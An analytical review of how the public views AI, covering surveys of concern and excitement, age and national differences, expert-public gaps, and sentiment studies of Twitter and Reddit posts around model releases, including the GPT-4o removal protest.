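A metaphor counts as human-like if its score is above zero. "AI is a teacher" passes because "he is a teacher" sounds much more natural than "it is a teacher". The warmth and competence scores measure whether each metaphor, represented as a list of numbers, lies closer to words such as "friendly" or to their opposites. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%.

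The last figure doesn't necessarily show early awe wearing off, because "computer" and "search engine" score high on competence, and people were moving away from them toward "teacher", "friend" and "assistant". Someone who called AI a computer in 2023 and a teacher in 2024 may well have come to think more highly of it. The scoring also makes mistakes, such as rating "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Averaging thousands of answers can reduce the effect of some of these errors, but an 8% change is small enough to need support from another method.

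The metaphors people used for AI helped predict their attitudes toward it. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted it, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who thought of AI as a god, a brain or a thief differed most clearly from the rest. The few who called it a thief trusted it less. Women, older people and people of color were more likely to describe AI in human terms.

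These results can't show whether metaphors change people's views or only reflect them. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favored rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast", though later attempts to reproduce that effect have had mixed results. Their own survey ended in August 2024, before agents were in wide use, when most people still thought of AI as something that answered questions.

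## What surveys show about excitement and concern

Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting metaphors in August 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) is the best source for a longer record of how Americans feel about AI, because it has asked national samples its question on excitement and concern six times.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
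| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern rose by 14 points, the mixed group shrank by 10 and the excited group shrank by 5. The figures have barely moved since. The 2026 sample of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the 2025 survey was about as precise, the margin for the difference between the two years is about 2.5 points, so the latest rise in concern may be due to chance. The 2021 question described AI as programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech. The wording changed the next year, which may partly explain that year's small fall in excitement.

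These surveys do not show the peak of enthusiasm that the hype cycle predicts. The excited group was largest in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and has never grown by more than one percentage point from one survey to the next. However, a short burst of enthusiasm could have occurred between surveys, because Pew did its 2022 fieldwork two weeks after ChatGPT's release and did not ask again until the following summer.

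Even without that gap, this would be a weak test of the hype cycle, because Pew's question doesn't cover how well AI works. People could have grown more concerned in 2023 either because GPT-4 impressed them or because they found it unreliable.

Other questions suggest that many people worry because they think the models are capable. Rainie and Anderson found that 56% of people who used language models in May 2026 thought the models were smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Most people who expect job losses seem to think AI will be able to do the work, although employers can also cut jobs because they believe false promises about AI.

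The answer options also matter, because Pew makes people weigh one feeling against the other. Quinnipiac University asked about each feeling separately in March 2026. Of 1,397 adults, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both concerned and excited. Someone who saw only Pew's 9% might think that excitement had almost disappeared.

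### Younger and older adults moved in opposite directions

The national figure has stayed flat since 2023 because two changes nearly cancel out. The table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park's breakdown of the same surveys.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
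| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026. Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in 2023, but by 2026 only people over 65 were more worried. The share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

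Each age group is only part of the sample, so its margin of error is larger than 1.8 points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point rise that continued over two years. The people in the group also change. A person who was 29 in 2021 was in the next group by 2026, and about two-fifths of the youngest group in 2026 were too young for the first survey. Some of the increase may therefore come from people who were already worried about AI when they turned 18.

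Work is a likely reason for young adults' concern. McClain and Park found that 73% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024, when they had been less pessimistic than people between 30 and 64. Young adults are also the heaviest users of chatbots, so familiarity has evidently not made this generation comfortable with them. But these figures compare age groups, and can't show that using a chatbot makes a person more worried, since the heaviest users among the under-30s could still be the least worried.

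### Who uses chatbots, and why others don't

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, June 2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed that February used chatbots and 24% used them every day, including 4% who used them "almost constantly". The comparable figure for 2024 was 33%, but Pew had then asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, and had asked only those who had heard of them. ChatGPT use rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though the wording of that question also changed in the last year.

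Other pollsters find more users than Pew does. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who had never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Rainie and Anderson's figure of 65% for use in the past week is also well above Pew's figure, from three months earlier, for any use at all. The two surveys' results are close for ChatGPT, at 43% and 44%, but not for Gemini. Rainie and Anderson found that 38% had used Gemini in the past week, while Pew found that 24% used it at all. Google has put Gemini into products that people already had, so perhaps they don't always think of it as a chatbot.

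Some people who say they don't use chatbots still read what language models write. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Even if every chatbot user reads these summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot.

Chatbot use falls with age. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* that 66% of adults under 30 use them, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those over 65. They also asked non-users how much each of five possible reasons for not using chatbots mattered.

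| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The third reason, distrust of accuracy, is one of the few direct measures of capability skepticism in a national poll. Since 51% of adults don't use chatbots, those who give it as a major reason make up about 23% of all adults. Lack of interest is more common but is weaker evidence of what people think of the technology, because someone may believe the claims made about AI and still have no use for a chatbot.

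Most people who don't use chatbots don't expect to start in the next 12 months. Only 5% thought it extremely or very likely that they would, another 16% thought it somewhat likely, and 40% said it was not at all likely. If everyone in the first two groups started, use would rise from 49% to about 60% of adults, still well below the roughly 90% who own a smartphone. People don't always predict their own habits well, however.

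### How people use something that worries them

In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, regularly used AI to create assignments and help with tests but was deeply concerned about its effects on children. These positions are consistent, since AI can save a teacher time and still be bad for her students.

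People tend to be more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. For its effect on them personally, the figures were 31% and 23%. Users were more positive still about what chatbots already did for them. Of all adults, 30% said that using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said it hurt their productivity. Half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users said chatbots helped.

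The contrast is sharper for critical thinking. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 42% of users said AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. Yet 55% of all adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. This resembles what communication researchers call the third-person effect, in which people tend to think the media influence others more than themselves. Users probably overrate themselves somewhat, but about half said they were at least sometimes lazy or took easy shortcuts when using chatbots, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on them, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

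Competition also gives people a reason to use AI when they would prefer that nobody did. For example, a student graded on a curve may think the whole class would learn more without chatbots, but she needs one to keep up if her classmates use them and can get ahead with one if they don't. Her use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that she approves of it. An employee who fears that AI will replace him may be in much the same position.

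People can also hope for one effect of AI while fearing another. In its late 2025 survey, Anthropic found that 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%.

Users can find a chatbot useful without trusting it completely. Rainie and Anderson found that two-thirds of users checked its answers against other sources. Asked about their feelings toward AI, 45% said they always or very often felt curious, 28% optimistic, 13% anxious and 9% threatened. The same people were often uneasy about society's future, though reasonably cheerful about their own use.

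### Too fast, and more harm than good

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers an October release from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The center surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 64% said AI's development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

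Pew's February survey found nearly the same majority, 63%, saying AI was moving too fast, but only 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Another 16% were not sure, an option that does not appear in the published AP-NORC results. It seems to have drawn people mainly away from "about right" and "too slow". In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 22% were content with the pace and 1% thought it was too slow. About three weeks earlier, 71% of respondents to a similar YouGov question had said AI was moving too fast. The majority is therefore solid, though its exact size depends on the wording.

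People who say that AI is developing too fast are unlikely to think that it has stalled. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He is worried because he believes the technology will work. But some people may mean that companies are releasing unfinished products too quickly, and a poll with three answers can't distinguish between these concerns.

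Quinnipiac asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives, and found that opinion became much more negative between April 2025 and March 2026. The table shows this and other trends from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| More good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% |
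| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Have used AI to research topics | 37% | 51% |

Expectations of harm, expectations of job losses and use of AI for research all rose by at least 11 points, while trust in AI's information did not change. Disappointment with accuracy therefore does not seem to be the main reason people became more negative. Trust did not rise even though the models became more accurate over that year, possibly because many people use the free versions and others had already formed their opinion of chatbots. Part of the growth in "more harm" answers came from people who previously had no opinion, a group that shrank from 18% to 11%.

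Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in daily life, while 34% thought it would do more good. These figures were much the same as in March, so public warnings about rogue AI agents before the poll had apparently not changed opinion much on this question. Even so, 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). When asked about American AI companies, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

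Some answers about AI partly reflect people's politics. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, which explains the pattern better than any change in the models.

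### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more excited or more concerned about it. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The concerned share was about half in the United States and Italy but only 16% in South Korea, where most people felt both equally. No country had more than about three in ten people who were mainly excited.

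In a 2024 survey used in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the polling company Ipsos asked people whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Agreement varied widely by country, reaching 83% in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. In a separate Ipsos poll, 63% of American adults agreed that AI products and services made them nervous, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*

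These rankings may partly reflect how the surveys were conducted. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. Respondents in some countries are also more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pew's question avoids this second problem by asking people to choose between feelings, but the Korean words for "excited" and "concerned" may not be exactly as strong as the English ones.

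The differences are still too large for translation alone to explain. People may judge AI by what recent economic change has done for them. Many adults in China have seen new technology arrive as their incomes rose rapidly, while Americans may remember factory closures and disappointment with social media. This explanation would fit the Ipsos results better than Pew's, since South Korea and Italy are both rich countries.

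The hype cycle can't account for such different reactions in Seoul and Rome, because it is a single curve that depends on a technology's maturity. People in both cities could use much the same chatbots in 2025 and had read about many of the same releases.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are far more enthusiastic about it than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed about 1,000 American experts, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 56% of the experts, but 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The figures for its effect on how people do their jobs were 73% and 23%. The public was more hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected AI to do good. Pew is a nonprofit that does not sell AI, so it had no obvious interest in the result.

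The experts know more about the technology, but they also chose to spend their careers on it and may profit from its success. Knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them and the public, since some experiments find that people with lower AI literacy are more open to using AI. The two groups may also agree about what the models can do. An economist and a truck driver could both expect self-driving trucks to work, but the economist might think of cheaper freight while the driver thinks of losing his job.

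Sacher and colleagues separated AI's abilities from its effects more carefully in Anthropic's survey of August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, describes the method. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. Both groups saw eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI could do each as well as a skilled expert. They were asked to consider only whether this would be technically possible, not whether anyone would use it.

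The two groups largely agreed about the present but differed about the future. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while the staff expected 75%. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, put the figure at 80% or higher. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers concluded that the groups probably expected different things of AI because they had experienced it differently, not because they held different theories of the labor market.

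The headline figures may slightly understate the gap. They exclude members of the public who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of public respondents, depending on the question. The 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030 were therefore only about 31% to 34% of all public respondents. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

The public looks skeptical only in comparison with Anthropic's employees. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the US economic growth that each person's answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% a year for US adults, about twice the usual rate in recent decades, and 17.1% for Anthropic staff. Few people in either group would have named these numbers themselves, and another model would give different ones. Still, someone who thought AI was mostly hype would be unlikely to give answers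 that implied such fast growth.

Expectations about what AI will be able to do can also change quickly. Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, and the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. That is a larger change in about a month than Pew has recorded in its concern figure since 2023. This is one comparison from a volunteer panel, but it suggests that people can change their minds about what AI will do without feeling much better or worse about it.

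Anthropic paid for this research, ran the staff poll itself and published the results about a month before it sold shares to the public. The company benefits from high expectations of AI, and staff who own shares have reasons to hold such expectations. However, Anthropic's sample of the public was large, and the second survey gave similar results overall. Still, a volunteer online panel leaves out people who are not online, and weighting by age or income cannot fully correct for that.

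### Whether people think AI is overhyped

National pollsters seldom ask people directly whether AI is overhyped or has lived up to what they had heard. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) came close, finding that a slight majority of adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In terms of Oliver's theory of satisfaction, AI exceeded these adults' expectations, but only about its pace. Someone may be surprised by how quickly chatbots have taken over customer service without finding them any more helpful.

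The plainest survey evidence of disappointment comes from Rainie and Anderson, who found that 51% of language model users had abandoned a particular chatbot because of poor or inaccurate performance. These people still counted as users of language models, and many had presumably switched to a competitor.

A direct question about whether models are overhyped would be hard to interpret because people could say yes for different reasons. Ruth, the accountant, would say yes because only six people used her firm's model, while an investor who admired the models would say yes because the shares seemed overpriced. Separate questions about present ability, further progress, value for money and effects on society would be more useful. Pollsters would also need to know which model each person had used and whether it was a free version.

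Pollsters would then have to ask the same people again after a major release. Pew is well placed to do this because it draws its samples from a standing panel whose members answer many surveys. Its published totals can't show whether the 52% who were mainly concerned in 2023 are the same people as the 52% in 2026, or how many of them were amazed by something between the two surveys.

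## What social media posts and news coverage show

Social media can fill the gaps between polls, because people post every day and their posts are dated. Researchers can compare the weeks before and after a release, and the people posting choose what to talk about. But they are not a representative sample of the public, because they post when they have something to say, often when something has gone wrong.

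### How researchers turn posts into percentages

Most of these studies follow the same steps. Researchers collect posts that contain a word such as "ChatGPT", or all the posts in certain forums, and remove duplicates, advertisements and automated accounts. A program then performs sentiment analysis, sorting the posts into positive, neutral and negative. In the better studies, people also label a sample by hand to see how often the program is right. Finally, the researchers compare the share of posts in each category across different periods.

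VADER, a program from 2014, scores a text between −1 and +1 by looking up its words in a list of scores and adjusting for negation and emphasis. It is fast, but it measures the mood of the words rather than the writer's opinion of the product. For example, "I cried when they took GPT-4o away" is a sad sentence by someone who loved GPT-4o. Some newer studies therefore ask a language model what the writer thinks of the product. Some posts are still hard to classify, such as Elon Musk's 2022 tweet, quoted by Bareis, that ChatGPT was "scary good", which expresses both awe and concern.

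Rahimzadeh and colleagues, whose Reddit study is the largest to compare many releases, had three people label 150 posts. The labelers agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The program caught 95% of the posts that most of the labelers called negative, but only 65% of the posts it marked positive were ones that most of them called positive. It marked 51 posts as negative and 34 as positive, compared with the labelers' 42 and 26, so it marked some posts as positive or negative that people considered neutral. These errors make the measured level of negativity less reliable, but they matter less for measuring changes, as long as the program makes the same mistakes before and after a release.

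### The first months of ChatGPT on Twitter

Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, collected 334,808 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT from the product's first ten weeks. Just over half were neutral, and positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by about five to three. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive), the weekly average fell from about 1.15 to 1.10, mainly because the share of positive tweets shrank and the share of neutral ones grew. The researchers checked 40 sentiment labels by hand and found nine wrong. They argued that such errors may cancel out in a large average. This is reasonable if errors are equally common in both directions, but 40 tweets are too few to show that they are.

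English tweets about ChatGPT were the most positive among the five largest languages. Opinion in English, French and German became slightly less favorable, while Japanese and Spanish tweets started low and improved. Leiter and his coauthors thought the topics might explain much of this. English tweets were more often about business and technology, while French and German ones dealt more with education and the news, and tweets about the news were the most negative. ChatGPT may also have worked better in English. The researchers translated every tweet into English before sorting it, so translation could also account for some of the difference.

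They also read 20 tweets that another program had labeled as fearful. Of the 18 that did express fear about ChatGPT or its effects, nine called it scary because it was so capable. A simple count of negative emotions would group these writers with people who thought ChatGPT was useless.

Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, followed the same hashtag until June 10, 2023. The share of negative tweets fell from 21.75% in December to 13.94% in June, while the share of positive tweets rose by about two points. Tweets about marketing, healthcare and art were more favorable than those about jobs, lawyers and cybersecurity. Pew recorded a large rise in concern among Americans over roughly the same period. The two results are compatible, because someone who adds #ChatGPT to a tweet in June is probably more interested in using the product than the average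 American.

### The claim that 100 days of tweets traced the hype cycle

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* used VADER to score the sentiment of tweets about generative AI from the 100 days after ChatGPT's release. The average score rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 roughly a month later and settled near 0.27 in the third month. The paper matches these movements to the peak, trough, slope and plateau of Gartner's hype cycle, and concludes that they validate it.

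Even if the figures are right, they don't show that reactions followed Gartner's hype cycle. Interest in a hit film also rises, falls and levels off. Gartner's curve differs from an ordinary fad because it recovers as products improve and more people adopt them, but here the score rose only 0.03 after falling 0.13. The low point also didn't look like a trough in other ways. The average tweet still scored above 0.05, VADER's usual cutoff for a positive text, and ChatGPT was gaining users quickly.

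The period, about three months, is also far too short for a full hype cycle, which Linden and Fenn say takes at least five years for a normal technology. The data ended around March 10, 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. If the paper is right, generative AI reached its plateau of productivity before the release of most of the AI products that companies now use.

Other studies of Twitter found no clear trough in those weeks. Leiter and colleagues saw only a slight decline, and Koonchanok and colleagues found that negative tweets became less common over a longer period. Koonchanok's team also tested VADER and two newer programs on 1,000 tweets they had labeled by hand, and one of the newer programs did best. *Hype and Adoption* reports no comparison with human labels.

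The paper also fits 28 emotions to the Kübler-Ross curve, a model of grief that runs from shock to acceptance, and gives the month in which each emotion peaked. The emotions would have peaked in some order regardless, and this order matches the model partly because the paper counts joy and admiration as shock, and relief as denial. To test either model more fairly, researchers would need to define a trough or a stage of grief in advance, then track both opinion and use for several years.

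### Who joined the conversation, and when

An average can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 programmers tweet about ChatGPT in December and 60 of them like it. In January the programmers' opinions stay the same, but 100 writers join in, and 20 of them like it. The favorable share drops from 60% to 40%.

In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue that this largely happened on Twitter. They collected 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 to February 1, 2023. They used a language model to classify each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT, and its labels matched a human checker's on 87% of a 500-tweet sample. They also used the model to infer the occupations of about 494,000 users from their profiles, then matched those occupations with a US government database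 of the skills each job requires.

People in jobs that need more mathematics were more likely to post favorable tweets and less likely to post unfavorable ones. The odds of a positive tweet instead of a neutral one fell by about 10% for each additional point on a scale of how much writing a job needs. Programmers, statisticians and security analysts joined the conversation early, while writers and editors tended to come later. On December 10 a man tweeted that he had published a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Many authors, editors and art directors criticized him, objecting both on ethical grounds and to the threat to their work.

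The researchers also compared countries, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national culture. Users in individualistic countries, where people put more weight on personal goals than on the group, joined early, as the researchers had expected, but were more negative rather than more positive. The researchers estimated that the odds of a tweet being negative instead of neutral were about 27% higher in a country that scored 40 points higher on individualism, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Users in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty posted fewer positive tweets, but not more negative ones. A country's acceptance of unequal power made no measurable difference. National scores are a poor guide to any individual user, and the program could identify a country for fewer than half of the users.

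Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that the conversation became less positive because skeptics joined, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. They show that users who joined later were less positive on average. But the average for a user who joined in January covers only January, while the average for one who joined in December also includes the first excited weeks. If everyone had become a little more critical in January, late arrivals would still have looked more negative than early ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same early users from week to week. The differences between occupations do make the study's explanation plausible, and they are a good reason to distrust any trend that doesn't account for who is posting.

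### Trust and distrust on Reddit

Later studies used posts from Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) examined posts from November 2022 to June 2025 and found somewhat more trust than distrust throughout. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, an August 2026 account of the same research, reports that of more than 230,000 posts, 31% expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither.

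Business leaders, academics and software developers expressed more trust than distrust, while journalists, AI ethicists and people the program classed as the general public expressed more distrust than trust. Trust increased modestly around several releases in 2023, but distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference that autumn.

In the Reddit posts, personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust. People wrote mostly about whether the models were accurate and reliable, and much less about whether the companies behaved ethically. National polls give a different impression because their questions are about jobs and society. The posts are therefore better evidence of doubts about the models' abilities than of ethical or social concerns, though Drexel University notes that people may be less likely to spell out ethical worries in a short post.

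### What Reddit users wrote around new releases

Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, written between October 2022 and December 2025. More than two-thirds came from two forums about ChatGPT and OpenAI. The researchers used a language model to identify 363,546 posts that mentioned a specific AI company or model, then measured sentiment in posts that mentioned only one.

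| Study | Platform and period | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiter and colleagues | Twitter, November 2022 to February 2023 | 30% | 52% | 18% |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Twitter, November 2022 to February 2023 | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Koonchanok and colleagues | Twitter, December 2022 to June 2023 | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Reddit, October 2022 to December 2025 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

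People often go to a product's Reddit forum because they need help, and the Reddit study used a different program and covered three more years, so the last row does not prove that the public turned against the models. The trends within Reddit are more informative.

Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%. Neutral posts fell from about 45% to 33%, and the positive share barely changed. For Anthropic's models, the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. On a trend line that gives less weight to brief spikes, Anthropic's positive share rose by 12 points and its negative share fell by 14. From the week of October 20, 2025, until the data ended that December, posts about its models were more often positive than negative.

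OpenAI's models improved greatly in those three years, so the growing negativity can't simply reflect their quality. Rising expectations could produce this result, as expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts. The change could also come from new users. ChatGPT's audience grew to include the general public, while Claude became popular with programmers, and people in technical jobs were already among the more favorable Twitter users in 2022. The researchers ruled out the possibility that Anthropic's results came from fans praising Claude in their own forums, since a larger share of posts about Claude was negative there (37%) than elsewhere (29%).

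The researchers compared sentiment over equal periods before and after each release (46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic and 25 for DeepSeek). Sentiment changed by a statistically significant amount after 17 of the 35 releases, while chance alone would produce about two such changes. The table shows four of the releases, with changes in percentage points.

| Release | Posts before and after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share | Main subject of the reaction |
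|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2,264 and 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 | Features shown but not yet available |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 119 and 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Overloaded servers |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 1,058 and 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 | A programming tool open to everyone |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 7,588 and 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Forced replacement of older models |

OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o showed a model that could talk in real time, accept interruptions and respond to what a phone's camera saw. Much of this was missing when people opened the app. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and the product rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme around any release in the study. Users complained more about features they had seen but couldn't use than about the text model. The share of posts with an emotional or humanlike view of the model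 also rose, by 8.2 points, and many of these posts were about its voice. The overall change in sentiment was small enough to be chance, so counting only positive and negative posts would not have shown this reaction.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had the worst change in sentiment of the releases the study discusses in detail, mainly because heavy demand caused error messages and downtime. Some users also complained that it refused politically sensitive questions or deleted its answers. Others called its engineers geniuses, and comparisons with rival models were among the most favorable posts. In the same weeks, investors were alarmed at how good R1 was. Sentiment worsened by 16 points, but with only 119 earlier posts to compare against, that figure could easily be nine points too high or too low. The number of posts also grew 19-fold, and most of the later ones probably came from newcomers,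 so the change doesn't measure people changing their minds.

Anthropic made Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work directly on a programmer's files, generally available at the same time as Claude 4. Posts about coding and automation increased, and complaints about inconsistent behavior declined. The researchers attribute the good reception to the model and tool together. In samples they read, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 posts in 100 to 64, but they drew the first sample from themes that later declined and the second from themes that grew, which exaggerates the difference. Complaints about prices and usage limits still rose by 3.1 points. After Claude 4.1 was released less than three months later, negative posts rose by 6.4 points as users reacted to a bug that Anthropic acknowledged and to new weekly limits.

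When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed most users' access to older models. Complaints about declining performance rose by 9.3 points, disappointment after the hype by 8.8 and frustration at removed features by 6.8. Some users had lost a familiar companion, while others found that their writing or programming routines no longer worked. When GPT-5.1 followed in November, positive posts rose by 3.1 points and negative ones fell by 4.3. This shift mostly reflected fewer complaints about GPT-5's launch, with little enthusiasm for GPT-5.1 itself.

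The exact sizes of the thematic changes are somewhat uncertain. Rahimzadeh and colleagues divided the posts into 365 batches, had a model propose themes for each batch, and checked each post only against its own batch's themes. After they merged duplicates, the list still contained "Expectation Gap", "Feature Expectation Gap" and "Expectation Mismatch". A theme could therefore seem to grow partly because the model had given the same complaint a different name in another batch. The researchers read 20 posts for each theme, so their accounts of what people were angry about are more reliable than a figure such as 19.4.

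### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protest against GPT-4o's removal. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work, and 6% did both. More than half fit none of the study's categories.

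When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, people who used GPT-4o for work had learned how it responded and built routines around it, so switching even to a better model would have taken them time. Others missed its conversational style. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

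Many protesters also objected that OpenAI had given them no choice. Posts that described the change as forced were more likely to mention users' rights. In the paper's abstract, Lai calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" of the protest, but the evidence is weaker than that, because Lai measured both ideas by searching the same posts for lists of words. Lai also says elsewhere in the paper that the results show associations, not causes. The explanation is still plausible, because people generally resist a change more when someone imposes it on them.

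*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a later study of the movement, sorts the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, including trust, a shared history of work, the style of its answers and the lack of an equivalent replacement. In some posts, people gave no reason and only asked readers to sign a petition.

Users often said that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested several generations of GPT models and concluded that they had not lost empathy. The users may still have noticed a real difference in style and described it as a loss of warmth. Their posts are good evidence that they felt something was missing, but not of what the company had changed.

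### Who posts, what gets seen, and who wrote it

All 1,482 posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, at a time when hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. Most of those users said nothing in public about losing GPT-4o, and some may not have noticed. Even a very large collection of posts can misrepresent users' opinions if satisfied and unhappy users post at different rates. Suppose that 900 of a product's 1,000 users are satisfied and 100 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the unhappy ones each post once about it, a researcher will find nine favorable posts and ten unfavorable ones. A release can also change who posts, even if nobody's opinion changes.

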